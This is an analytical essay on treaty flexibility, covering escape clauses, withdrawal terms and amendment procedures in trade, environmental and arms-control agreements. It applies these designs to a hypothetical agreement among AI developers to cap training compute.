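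In a simplified version of the cap, a developer can accept terms worth 2 per period forever, or refuse, get 1 this period, and hope for terms worth 4 per period afterward. If it doesn't get them, it accepts the original offer one period late. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of better terms is above one half when the discount factor is 0.5, but a chance above one in eight is enough when it is 0.8.

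Rosendorff and Milner argue that escape clauses ease this problem. The initial division of gains matters less if a party can get relief from it later and neither side knows who will need that relief. They also expect escape clauses to be less burdensome and more likely to succeed than renegotiating a whole agreement. But their model assumes two identical countries, and they acknowledge that a country better able to absorb shocks would want a higher k. AI developers differ greatly, so a rich company could afford to insist on a high penalty for using the clause, while a smaller one that depended on its next model would want a low one. They might then bargain as hard over k as they would have over the cap.

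How much flexibility the parties need also depends on how much the agreement demands, which Johns (2014), in *Depth versus rigidity in the design of international trade agreements*, calls depth. For a cap on training, depth would be how far the cap falls below what the developers would otherwise train. In Johns's model, greater depth makes both full compliance and a stable agreement less likely. Greater rigidity makes full compliance more likely but the agreement less stable. Johns therefore predicts that deep agreements will be flexible and shallow ones rigid. Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015), in *The politics of trade agreement design*, found that deeper preferential trade agreements, in which members give one another better market access than outsiders get, were more flexible, though there were conditions on using the added flexibility.

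The conditions attached to an escape clause seem to affect how well an agreement works. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2016), in *Does Institutional Design Matter?*, estimated how the design of preferential trade agreements affects trade between pairs of countries. Agreements with unrestricted escape clauses increased trade less than those with no escape clause, while agreements with moderately restricted clauses increased it more. This fits Rosendorff and Milner's argument that escape should be possible but carry a penalty. However, the evidence comes from trade, where a lapse does less damage than the release of a dangerous AI system could.

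### How parties exploit flexibility

An escape clause can make the events it covers more common, because people take less care when others bear part of the consequences. Economists call this moral hazard. A developer that knows it can exceed the cap to fulfil an urgent contract has less reason to avoid signing such contracts. If it signed more of them, the chance of a shock would rise above the one in ten used in the example.

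A larger payment reduces this temptation. When k is just above 2, each shock leaves the developer almost 7 better off than compliance would, so it has a strong reason to arrange more shocks, but this gain shrinks to almost nothing as k approaches 9. The other developer also does at least as well as under normal cooperation if k is 3 or more. Moral hazard is therefore a reason to set k near the top of the workable range, but weaker enforcement eliminates that part of the range first.

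Amendment and renegotiation also expose parties to hold-up once they have spent money on complying. Boockmann and Thurner (2002), in *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties*, argue that this danger can discourage parties from making irreversible investments. Suppose an agreement is worth $3 billion to a developer, which must first cancel a data centre at a loss of $2 billion. After the cancellation, a rival threatens to leave the agreement unless the developer pays it $2 billion. The developer pays, because that leaves it with $1 billion of the agreement's benefits and refusing would leave it with none. Counting the data centre, it has lost $1 billion by joining. If it foresees this, it will keep the data centre or never sign.

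The risk depends on how a rule requires parties to comply. Boockmann and Thurner compare two treaties on oil pollution at sea. The 1954 convention limited how much oil tankers could discharge but let shipowners decide how to meet the limit. Its 1973 successor required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and owners could not recover the cost of these if the treaty failed. A cap on training resembles the earlier convention if developers can meet it by training smaller models on hardware they keep. A duty to dismantle data centres or rebuild chips would be closer to the later one.

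Majority voting on amendments makes hold-up worse, according to Boockmann and Thurner, because a party that threatens to leave can play groups of members against each other. Even without threats, a risk-averse party may hesitate to invest if a majority could later wipe out the return. Economists have proposed solutions for private contracts, such as giving one side all the bargaining power in a renegotiation and having a court enforce a fixed fallback, but no court could do this for states. That leaves unanimity, which protects parties that invest but gives every party a veto.

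A single agreement can require unanimity for some amendments and a majority for others. Boockmann and Thurner expect annexes and other supplementary texts to have looser amendment rules than main treaties because they put smaller investments at risk. Developers could require unanimity to change any duty that involves dismantling equipment, and let a majority adjust the compute threshold.

### When nobody can verify the shock

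If the developers could prove their shocks to each other, a free escape clause would be enough. The cap would lapse for any developer with a confirmed shock and still bind everyone else. In practice, a company knows far more than its rivals about its own contracts, investors and security.

*Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) studies trade agreements in which governments can't observe the political pressure on one another. The agreement sets a maximum tariff for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times. If governments can use the higher maximum without giving anything up, they can all claim exceptional pressure, and it becomes in effect the only maximum. Similarly, if AI developers agreed to a cap of 10^27 operations but could claim an exception up to 10^28 without giving anything up, the cap would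 in effect be 10^28.

A payment solves this problem because a developer still has to decide whether escape is worth paying k, even if it doesn't have to prove its shock. In the example, any payment between 2 and 9 works even if neither developer can observe the other's shocks. The other developers don't need proof of why a developer exceeded the cap, but they must still be able to detect that it did.

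Bagwell and Staiger consider two other ways to discourage casual use of the escape clause. An agreement could require a government that uses the clause to set its tariff at exactly the higher level, which would be too high for a government under mild pressure. An AI agreement would have to order a developer to train a model at the full 10^28, which would defeat the purpose of a safety agreement. An agreement could also make a party wait before it can use the clause again. After a safeguard ends, World Trade Organization rules bar the government from imposing another in the same industry for as long as the last one was in force. In the developers' example, a wait of one period would be too short, because a developer would gain 2 from casual use and give up only a one-in-ten chance of gaining 9 in the next period, which is worth at most 0.72 today. The wait would have to last at least four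 periods.

Parties can also require proof where evidence exists. Helfer describes trade exceptions that require a government to show that specified circumstances apply and allow other members to challenge its claim. A developer could prove that a major cyberattack had taken place but would struggle to prove that its investors were about to leave.

### What could AI developers pay with?

The models describe governments setting tariffs, so applying them to AI developers requires inference. Cash would be the simplest payment, but a fixed sum that would ruin a small developer might not deter a large one. The payment should also grow with the advantage a developer gains by exceeding the cap.

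Disclosure could have that property. A developer that exceeded the cap might have to give the other parties its safety test results and a description of its training method. The more valuable the method, the more the developer would lose by sharing it, and the information would compensate its rivals. But this could spread a dangerous technique, so the developer might have to disclose some of the information to a government body instead. That would still burden the developer, but it would no longer compensate its rivals.

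A forced delay would instead let the developer train the larger model but bar it from selling access for, say, six months. This would remove much of the reason to exceed the cap for a commercial contract and give rivals time to catch up. To avoid penalizing a real emergency, the rule could allow limited uses during the delay, such as repairing software after an attack. A delay would do less to deter a developer that wanted the model mainly for its own research.

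The parties could also suspend a developer's access to something they share, such as a pool of computing power or information about security threats. This penalty could work without a court if the parties controlled the resource and the developer could not easily replace it. Suspending access to a joint safety-testing centre would be a mistake, because the developer would lose outside scrutiny just as it was training a riskier model.

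Whatever the payment is, its workable range will change as the technology develops. If the normal payoff from cheating rose from 5 to 8, a payment of 4 would no longer discourage casual use, because the floor would have risen from 2 to 5. Developers would therefore need a procedure for adjusting k as well as the cap.

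## Do real treaties follow these predictions?

Treaties on uncertain subjects tend to be more flexible, but it is less clear that uncertainty is the reason. Early tests relied on case studies, which scholars typically chose to illustrate the theory they were presenting. Koremenos instead drew a random sample from the more than 50,000 agreements that states had registered with the United Nations, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security.

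*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) describes how her team turned these texts into data. One group of coders used background research to judge which problems the parties had faced, such as uncertainty or an incentive to cheat. A separate group answered more than 500 questions about each agreement's design. If the same people had done both jobs, a coder who noticed an escape clause might have inferred that the parties had been uncertain.

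The typical agreement in the sample ends on a fixed date, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book on the project. More than 80 percent of economic agreements have such a date, compared with just over half of environmental ones. The average agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause. These figures alone cannot test the theory, because economic and environmental agreements differ in many ways besides uncertainty.

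Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, tested her model directly on a random sample and found strong support for it. States used fixed terms more when they were more uncertain or more risk-averse, and less when such terms were more burdensome. Uncertainty was hard to measure, however. Thompson notes that Koremenos classed environmental agreements on reducing pollution as highly uncertain. That is reasonable given the subject, but it doesn't show what the negotiators were worried about.

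Agreements with fixed terms also take less time to negotiate. Those without fixed terms took twice as long as short-term agreements, according to *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014), which also used a random sample. This fits Fearon's argument that parties bargain harder over terms that will last.

### When parties are also tempted to cheat

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined whether enforcement problems affected the withdrawal clauses of 142 treaties. They distinguished the notice period, which runs from a party's announcement that it will withdraw until it leaves, from the waiting period, during which no party may withdraw.

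According to Helfer's summary, they found that treaties addressing an enforcement problem were more likely to have long notice periods. Treaties addressing a commitment problem, meaning a risk that a government will later lose the will to keep a promise it now means, were more likely to have long waiting periods. Human rights agreements almost always had a withdrawal clause, while more than half of security agreements had none.

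Parties that are both uncertain and tempted to cheat can include a flexibility clause but restrict its use, for example by requiring long notice or the other parties' approval. Koremenos found that notice and waiting periods vary systematically, although some scholars had dismissed withdrawal clauses as text that nobody thought much about. In her view, these details are meant to prevent opportunistic use. The penalty in Rosendorff and Milner's model has a similar purpose, but a notice period delays a party's departure rather than penalizing it.

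### Do escape clauses lead states to promise more?

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this on world trade rules. These rules let a government impose extra duties on imports that are dumped, meaning sold at unfairly low prices. A government can use this exception only if it has its own antidumping law, so Kucik and Reinhardt could compare countries with and without such a law.

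Countries with an antidumping law were more likely to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice. Governments often use the antidumping exception. They opened more than 2,900 investigations between 1995 and 2006, about nine times as many as under comparable exceptions. However, governments choose whether to pass these laws, and those that already plan to open their markets have the most reason to do so. Any estimate of the law's effect has to separate it from the effect of those plans.

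Governments do not always take as much flexibility as they can get. Most WTO members could raise their tariffs significantly without breaking their WTO commitments, and some could immediately more than double their protection, while others have almost no room to raise tariffs. In *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011), Pelc explains the difference by arguing that governments must give something up both to obtain flexibility and to use it. His example also shows that an agreement with loose limits can be flexible without an escape clause.

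### Distrust between the parties

Conjecture F1 concerns uncertainty about the world, but *A springboard or a safeguard?* (Laurens 2024) found signs that uncertainty about the other parties matters more. Laurens scored the "adaptability" of 1,137 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015 by counting four kinds of provision: monitoring, feedback from outsiders, procedures for amendments or additions, and standing bodies.

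She then measured the parties' affinity in three ways. Political affinity was the similarity of their votes in the UN General Assembly, experience was the number of environmental agreements they had already made together, and cultural affinity was higher when they came from fewer regions of the world. Laurens found that agreements between friendly states had fewer of these provisions, the reverse of what we would expect if states used them mainly to build on a good relationship.

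| Measure of affinity | Chance of all four provisions at the lowest affinity | At the highest affinity |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 9% | 2% |
| Cultural | 14% | 3% |
| Shared experience | 5% | 3% |

The political result is the most reliable. The effect of experience was small and statistically weak. The cultural measure partly reflects the number of parties, since larger groups usually span more regions. When Laurens used the distance between capitals instead and accounted for the number of signatories separately, the political effect remained significant but the cultural effect did not.

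Another of her results does not fit F1 well. Agreements were more adaptable when states had already made many others on the same issue, even though the states presumably understood the issue better by then. Laurens suggests that drafters may have copied provisions from older treaties. If so, some clauses are there out of habit, and a researcher who assumed that every clause was included to solve a problem would overstate how deliberate the design was.

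Laurens's index also includes much that the Rational Design framework would not call flexibility, such as monitoring. Distrustful parties would naturally want monitoring because it helps them learn what others are doing. Larger groups had more adaptable agreements, which seems to contradict conjecture F3, but they also have more need for secretariats and committees, which raise the score. Laurens had no data on negotiators' motives, so distrust is an inference from the pattern.

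Parties that already cooperate may not need as many flexibility clauses. Copelovitch and Putnam argue in *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* that the existing legal and institutional setting significantly affects how long states make their agreements last. Earlier agreements between the same parties can reduce the need for flexibility in a new one. Laurens gives the example of a 1970 convention on hunting and bird protection between Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. It had none of her four kinds of provision, but an existing committee of the three countries' ministers amended it several times.

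### Which agreements change?

Many agreements never formally change, whatever their clauses allow. In *Checking for Updates*, Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023) followed 371 environmental agreements, each among at least three states, and recorded every amendment and protocol (a further treaty attached to the first). By the end of 2015, the parties had formally changed only 141 of them, or 38 percent. Some of the rest changed informally through decisions at meetings, which the data do not cover.

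Agreements with provisions on amendments or additions changed at about twice the rate of those without. For amendments alone, the rate was about five times as high. Regular meetings of the parties also seemed to make changes more frequent, but that result depended on how the researchers handled a few treaties with very many changes. The most frequently changed treaty in the sample, on pollution from ships, had no such meetings. Provisions for consulting scientists, companies or the public had no clear effect.

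Changes in membership were a stronger predictor. By the model's estimate, an agreement that no signatory had ratified would change at least 26 times as fast as one that all had ratified. Few agreements are at either extreme. By the same estimate, an agreement with a ratifying share ten percentage points lower would change about 40 percent faster. Laurens and colleagues argue that when a state refuses to ratify, the other parties learn that it is dissatisfied and so have a reason to offer better terms.

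New members can also change what a group wants. Ten countries concluded the whaling convention in 1946, mostly to keep whale stocks large enough to hunt. By 1982 it had 37 members, many with no previous interest in whaling, and they set the commercial catch limit to zero. The whaling nations no longer controlled how the group used its procedure for adjusting quotas.

Agreements among states with more divergent preferences also changed faster. Laurens worried that parties who adopt these provisions to protect themselves might be less willing to use them to improve a treaty. The faster change is somewhat reassuring, but the data don't show whether each change was an improvement.

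### The motives behind flexibility

Thompson argues that a correlation between uncertainty and flexibility proves little, because almost every issue involves some uncertainty and almost every agreement has some flexibility. He therefore used meeting records, government documents and interviews to study what negotiators wanted in the climate talks from 1995 to 2001.

The theory explains the first stage well. Before the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which limited the emissions of industrialized states, advisers in several governments recommended flexibility because of scientific uncertainty. Every delegation's proposal included reviews based on new science. The final text had reviews, five-year commitment periods and a choice of ways to meet each target, including cutting emissions at home and buying credits from other states. Concern about costs does not fully explain this flexibility,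 because the European Union accepted the deepest cut, 8 percent, while arguing for restrictions on some of the cheaper ways to achieve it.

By 2000, however, governments had a clearer idea of what compliance would cost. Japan, Canada and Russia wanted more credit for carbon absorbed by forests. They gained leverage when the United States withdrew in 2001, because the protocol could take effect only if it covered 55 percent of industrialized states' emissions and the United States accounted for 36 percent. Russia threatened not to ratify and nearly doubled its forest allowance, from 17.6 million to 33 million tons of carbon a year. The new forest rules reduced the average cut from 5.2 percent below 1990 levels to about 2 percent.

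Someone who read only the treaty texts could easily conclude that uncertainty produced both rounds of flexibility. Some governments used uncertainty as a bargaining tactic. Saudi Arabia, an oil exporter, for example, repeatedly asked for more studies before negotiations began.

### Duffield's critique

In *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, Duffield (2003) raised related objections to the whole framework. He considered it too narrow because it excludes unspoken bargains and does not treat power, existing institutions and ideas as separate causes. He also found its concepts too loose, because it refers to the "extent" of uncertainty but gives no way to measure it, and many of the case studies noted only that some uncertainty existed.

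Duffield also thought the evidence was thin. Of the eight studies in the original project, five covered F1, four covered F2 and only one covered F3. Five of the eight dealt with economic issues, and two were mainly formal models. Even so, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal reported strong support for 11 of their 16 conjectures, including five that appeared in only one or two studies.

In the project's conclusion, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal had defended their omissions. They saw power as compatible with the framework and argued that omitting it need not bias the results, since it was not clearly correlated with the causes they studied. Duffield disagreed, because power can affect how much a party loses when others cheat and how much it cares about its share.

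Koremenos's later work answers part of this critique. Its random sample is better evidence than eight selected studies, and its use of separate coders makes it harder to fit the measure of uncertainty to the result. By 2016, she also considered relative power essential to any analysis of design. But coders still have to judge how uncertain negotiators were. The Kyoto talks also support Duffield's point about power, because Russia won its larger allowance when the others needed its ratification.

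### The agreements that nobody signed

These samples include only agreements that states concluded. If uncertainty prevents some agreements altogether, the samples can mislead. Suppose that negotiators write 100 drafts on well-understood subjects and 100 on uncertain ones. Out of habit, they put an exit clause in half of each group. They sign every draft except 40 of the 50 that cover uncertain subjects and lack an exit clause.

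| Subject | Flexible agreements signed | Rigid agreements signed | Share that are flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well understood | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Uncertain | 50 | 10 | 83% |

A researcher would find a strong link between uncertainty and flexibility, even though nobody chose the clauses with uncertainty in mind. The link would still be useful because it would show that flexible drafts are more likely to survive, but it would not show that negotiators design agreements as the theory assumes.

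The same gap can make flexible agreements look less successful than they are. Suppose that, with or without an exit clause, 90 percent of agreements on well-understood subjects succeed and 60 percent of those on uncertain subjects do. The rigid agreements then succeed 85 percent of the time and the flexible ones only 75 percent, because half of the flexible ones deal with uncertain subjects, compared with a sixth of the rigid ones. The exit clause doesn't lower the success rate in this example, and more drafts would have become agreements if all of them had included it.

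Treaty texts are also an imperfect guide to what parties do. Koremenos (2014) argues that states sometimes leave out important provisions on purpose. For example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment provisions, while the coffee agreements of the 1960s set them out in detail. Parties may likewise have an unwritten understanding about when they will tolerate a lapse, which researchers coding the text would miss.

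A written clause may not work as its drafters intended. Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, under international supervision. Helfer describes two studies of these clauses. One, covering 1976 to 2007, found that the governments most likely to use them were stable democracies with strong courts and voters who could remove their leaders. The other found that autocracies, but not democracies, committed more violations during declared emergencies, including violations of rights that the treaties never allow governments to suspend. Domestic checks on governments seem to have mattered more than the wording of the clause.

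### What carries over to AI companies?

None of these samples contains an agreement among companies, so applying the results to AI developers takes judgement. Laurens's finding about distrust probably applies best, because it depends on rivalry rather than on the parties being states. Competing developers are likely to want reporting and reviews even if they agree about the dangers of AI. Companies that already share a regulator or an industry body might need fewer provisions in the agreement itself, as the three Benelux countries did.

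The lesson about leverage may apply even more strongly to a handful of companies than to the states in the climate talks. If a limit on training made sense only while the five largest developers took part, and one left, each of the remaining four could demand looser terms in return for staying. Agreeing in advance on how many members the limit needs would not remove that leverage. Kyoto's 55 percent rule was such a threshold, and it strengthened Russia's bargaining position.

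Long notice periods for withdrawal are harder to use in agreements among AI developers than in treaties, because a company in a voluntary accord could announce its departure and exceed the agreed limit the same day. Even a binding twelve-month notice period might be too long if the limit became outdated within six months.

The slow pace of treaty change is also a poor model for agreements among AI developers. Parties to an environmental agreement can sometimes leave its text unchanged for decades and adapt through informal decisions, but a fixed limit on computation could become useless after one improvement in training methods. Companies can also merge, go bankrupt or sell their models, so their agreement would have to specify whether the buyer of a model must keep the seller's promises.

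## How have treaties on changing technologies updated their rules?

Treaties that keep up with changing technology usually replace the default amendment rules with a quicker procedure, at least for part of the text. The default rules, in Articles 39 to 41 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, apply when a treaty has no procedure of its own. They allow the parties to amend a treaty by agreement, but a party that doesn't accept the change remains bound only by the earlier terms.

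A treaty can therefore end up with two sets of rules. Suppose 20 states cap training runs at 10^27 operations, and 15 of them later agree to lower the cap to 10^26. The lower cap applies among the 15, while the old cap still applies between each of them and the other five. A state that joins later is bound by the lower cap toward the 15 and the old cap toward the five, unless it declares otherwise.

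Article 41 also lets a few parties modify a treaty among themselves if the treaty doesn't prohibit this and the change neither affects the other parties' rights nor undermines the treaty's purpose. Two states could use it to lower their own cap, but they could hardly raise the cap, because the others joined for protection from larger models.

### What environmental treaties provide

Bélanger and Morin (2024), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, surveyed 691 environmental agreements, each among at least three states, signed between 1857 and 2015. Slightly under half, 335, had their own amendment rules. The share of new agreements with such rules rose from roughly a third in the 1950s and 1960s to almost 70 percent by the early 2000s. Some agreements have one procedure for the main text and another for annexes, so the survey found 491 procedures in all.

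Bélanger and Morin sorted these by how much control each party keeps over a change, how easily the treaty can adapt, and whether parties can end up with different duties.

| Procedure | Can one party block a change for everyone? | Can a party stay out of a change? | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Yes | No, since nothing changes until all accept | About a third | 0.87 |
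| Soft veto | Yes, when the parties vote | Yes, by not ratifying | 20% | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | No | Yes | 39% | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | No | Usually only by leaving the treaty | 6% | 1.40 |

More than half of the amendment procedures give every party a veto, so an amendment clause doesn't by itself make a treaty easy to change. Treaties with soft-majority procedures change most often, but the voting rule may not be the only reason, because drafters often choose that procedure for technical annexes, which need frequent updates anyway.

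States rarely give up their right to refuse changes to a treaty. Only 16 of the 491 procedures could bind a state that neither accepted a change nor left the treaty, and most of those concern minor matters or states with little at stake. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, for example, lets a majority bind the other parties, but its original parties, which included the states with weapons to test, kept a veto. Agreements that include the United States or Russia are also more likely to have hard vetoes. An AI treaty would need the states where the leading developers work, and those states would probably ask for vetoes too.

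If parties can reject an amendment, even a few rejections can leave the old text governing many of the relationships between parties. Bélanger and Morin count these relationships in pairs. Six members form 15 pairs, and the old text still governs five of them if one member rejects an amendment, or nine if two do. A treaty on toxic chemicals can work despite this. The 2001 Stockholm Convention does, although Australia had accepted none of 20 additions to its list when the survey appeared. A cap on AI training might not work if developers could reject amendments, because one that kept the old, higher cap could pull ahead of all the rest.

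### Majority votes on ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, lets a majority bind all parties. Paragraph 9 of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the current text of the protocol's control measures, covers "adjustments" to the limits on substances already in the protocol. A proposal must be based on the parties' regular scientific assessments and reach the parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties first seek consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment takes effect six months after the UN sends out the decision, without ratification, and no party can opt out.

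The parties used this procedure in September 2007 to speed up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted to replace more damaging chemicals. HCFC production had been rising in developing countries, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD 2008) reported a link between this rise and incentives accidentally created by the Kyoto Protocol's carbon-credit scheme. The new schedule became binding on all parties on 14 May 2008, about eight months after the meeting. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018.

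The Montreal Protocol's voting rule for adjustments has changed. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest users a strong position. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced the consumption test. The current text, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, requires separate majorities of developing and developed countries, so developing countries can block an adjustment as a group. Parties to a cap on AI training would also have to decide whether to weight votes. Weighting them by computing power would give most control to the companies or states with the most to lose from a tighter cap, but equal votes might drive them away.

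Adding a new substance takes longer because the parties have to amend the protocol. *Article 9* of the 1985 convention to which the protocol belongs, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, again lets two-thirds of those voting adopt an amendment. But the amendment binds only parties that ratify it, and normally takes effect only after two-thirds of all parties have done so.

The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties adopted it on 15 October 2016 and lowered the threshold for it to take effect to 20 ratifications. They reached that number on 17 November 2017, and the amendment took effect on 1 January 2019, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Story*. By November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported. The other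 22, including Iran, Iraq and Qatar, still had no duty to cut HFCs ten years after the vote.

This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of adjustments. The 2007 decision accelerated a phase-out that the parties had already accepted, while Kigali added a new group of chemicals for a new reason. States would probably not have let a majority impose such a change on them. In 1990 the parties recommended a faster amendment procedure in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/16*, but Article 9 still requires ratification.

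### Silence as consent in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, once needed a set share of governments, often two-thirds, to accept each treaty amendment before it took effect. Governments were slow to respond even when they had no objection, and the IMO blames the requirement for long delays. The remedy was tacit acceptance, under which an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object first.

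The convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) uses tacit acceptance for most of its technical annex. i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* reproduces the steps in Article VIII.

1. The IMO circulates a proposal at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. Two-thirds of the parties present and voting adopt it, with at least a third of all parties in the room.
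3. Governments have two years to object, or a different period of at least one year if the same majority chooses one.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
5. Otherwise it takes effect six months later for every party that did not object. Even then, a government can exempt itself for up to a year.

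The shortest possible wait after the IMO sends out an adopted amendment is therefore 18 months. One set of amendments, adopted on 20 May 2004, took effect about 25 months later, on 1 July 2006. Tacit acceptance was thus only slightly faster than ratification of the well-supported Kigali Amendment, which took 26 months, but shipowners knew the likely date from the start, and the change applied to every party that didn't object. Bélanger and Morin report that governments have amended SOLAS 58 times.

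Agreements on pollution from ships use the same method. In spring 2026 governments created a zone in the north-east Atlantic with stricter limits on ships' emissions. The zone will enter into force on 1 September 2027 and take effect a year later, according to inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026).

Counting silence as acceptance helps only after governments have adopted a change, so opponents can concentrate on stopping the adoption vote. In April 2025, governments approved a draft of the Net-Zero Framework, which would set limits and charges on ships' greenhouse gases. They were due to adopt it that October, but a simple majority adjourned the session. The United States had threatened to retaliate against supporters, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). By the following spring, 59 countries backed the draft and 51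 wanted to reopen it, Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reported. If those 110 had voted on adoption, supporters would have needed two-thirds, or 74 votes. Governments have put off the decision until at least 2027, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), and the rules would not take effect until 16 months after adoption.

### New nerve agents on the chemical weapons list

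The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter rule for amending its main text. A majority of all parties must vote for the amendment with none voting against, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. But Article XV has a separate procedure for technical and administrative changes, including changes to the lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection.

The head of the convention's secretariat has 60 days to evaluate a proposal. The 41-state Executive Council then has 90 days to recommend adopting or rejecting it. If no party objects within another 90 days, the recommendation stands. If any party objects, the proposal goes to a conference of all the parties, which can decide by a two-thirds majority if it can't reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect for all parties 180 days after they are notified, and none can opt out.

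In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, which the convention's lists of chemicals did not cover. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed additions that October, and Russia later proposed its own. The Council recommended the three countries' proposal in January 2019, and the parties approved both sets of additions by consensus at their conference on 27 November. These were the first changes to the lists, and they took effect on 7 June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal.

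Poisoning somebody with Novichok was already illegal under the convention during those 20 months. The convention bans any toxic chemical that a party doesn't hold for a permitted purpose, whether or not it is listed. The missing entries weakened declarations and inspections but not the ban. Drafters of an AI agreement could similarly limit the damage from an outdated number by adding a general duty not to build systems for a prohibited purpose. But this duty would be harder to verify than a cap, and it would not cover a developer that created a dangerous ability by accident.

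### The right to object to whaling limits

Under the whaling convention of 1946, a commission can change catch limits, seasons and protected species with three-quarters of the votes cast, but any government can exempt itself from a change by objecting. If no government objects, the change takes effect after 90 days. An objection delays it for all governments by another 90 days, so that the others can decide whether they still want to be bound when a competitor will not be. The change then applies to every government that hasn't objected.

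The zero limit on commercial whale catches passed in July 1982 by 25 votes to 7, with 5 abstentions, and applied from the 1985–86 season. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected. Peru later withdrew its objection, as did Japan after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Norway kept its objection, so it did not break the convention when it resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

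An objection works much like a permanent escape clause that a state can use without compensating the others. Rosendorff and Milner's model suggests that parties will overuse such a clause, and the states with the most interest in whaling were the ones that objected. Still, the right to object gave them a reason to stay in the treaty while a new majority changed the rules, and most other members did stop commercial whaling. The same right would work much worse in a cap on AI, because the developers most likely to object would also be those closest to exceeding it.

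### Reviews and fixed terms

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in March 1970 for an initial term of 25 years. Article X required a conference at the end of that term to decide, by a majority of all parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. It did not list letting the treaty lapse as an option. In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, as part of a package that included disarmament principles, stronger reviews and a resolution on the Middle East.

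The NPT's first term gave the parties time to learn, as in Koremenos's model, but the deadline also gave states without nuclear weapons a single chance to demand something in return for renewal. The treaty still has a review every five years, and the conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without agreement on a substantive final document. The NPT has never been amended, and amending it is nearly impossible because a majority of the parties must agree, including every recognised nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

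The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, have never amended its text, but they use regular reviews to agree on what it covers. Article XII required a review after five years that would consider new scientific developments, and the parties have held more roughly every five years since. In 1996, they confirmed that the ban extends to genetic engineering and applications of genome studies. They could do this without an amendment because the ban depends on what an agent is for rather than on a list of germs.

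The reviews have been less useful for adding duties. The convention has no inspection system, and negotiations to create one collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. Review conferences work by consensus, so one government can stop them from doing more than restating the existing rules. A review clause in an AI agreement would have the same weakness unless the parties agreed in advance who could act on the reviews' findings.

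The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has no regular review. A majority of its parties can bring an amendment into force for those that accept it, which is an easier standard than the NPT's, yet the parties have never amended it. Its broad principles have lasted partly because states filled in details elsewhere, including in conventions on liability in 1972 and registration in 1975. States have also interpreted the treaty for themselves. It forbids them to claim territory in space but has no explicit rule on minerals that companies extract there, and in 2015 the United States passed a law letting its citizens own what they mine.

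### Who should hold the power to change a rule?

Letting every party veto amendments is tolerable when a treaty's rules are defined by purpose, as in the Biological Weapons Convention. It would be dangerous in an AI agreement that sets a numerical limit, because one new training method can make the limit obsolete.

Qualified majorities can change rules without every member's consent, but states in the minority may object, as Norway did, leave, or refuse to join. The Montreal Protocol's double majority reduces this risk because neither developing nor developed countries can outvote the other group. An AI agreement might similarly require a majority of the states with leading developers and a majority of the states without them.

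Letting experts decide would be quicker still, but states seldom do it. Under the Montreal Protocol experts assess the science, and under the Chemical Weapons Convention the secretariat evaluates proposals, but governments make the decisions. Bélanger and Morin note that earlier researchers looked for true delegation in amendment procedures and found little or none. Governments have reason to hesitate, because technical choices can greatly benefit some of them at the expense of others. AI presents a further difficulty, because many of the people who understand the newest systems work for the companies under the rules. An expert panel might hold a narrower power, such as lowering a cap for 90 days while the parties prepare to vote.

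### Hard purposes, easy numbers

SOLAS, the Montreal Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention all make their basic duties hard to change and their technical details easier to change. Changes to the SOLAS articles, for instance, require explicit acceptance by two-thirds of the parties and bind only the parties that accept them. This two-tier design lets a state accept quick updates without worrying that they will fundamentally change the treaty.

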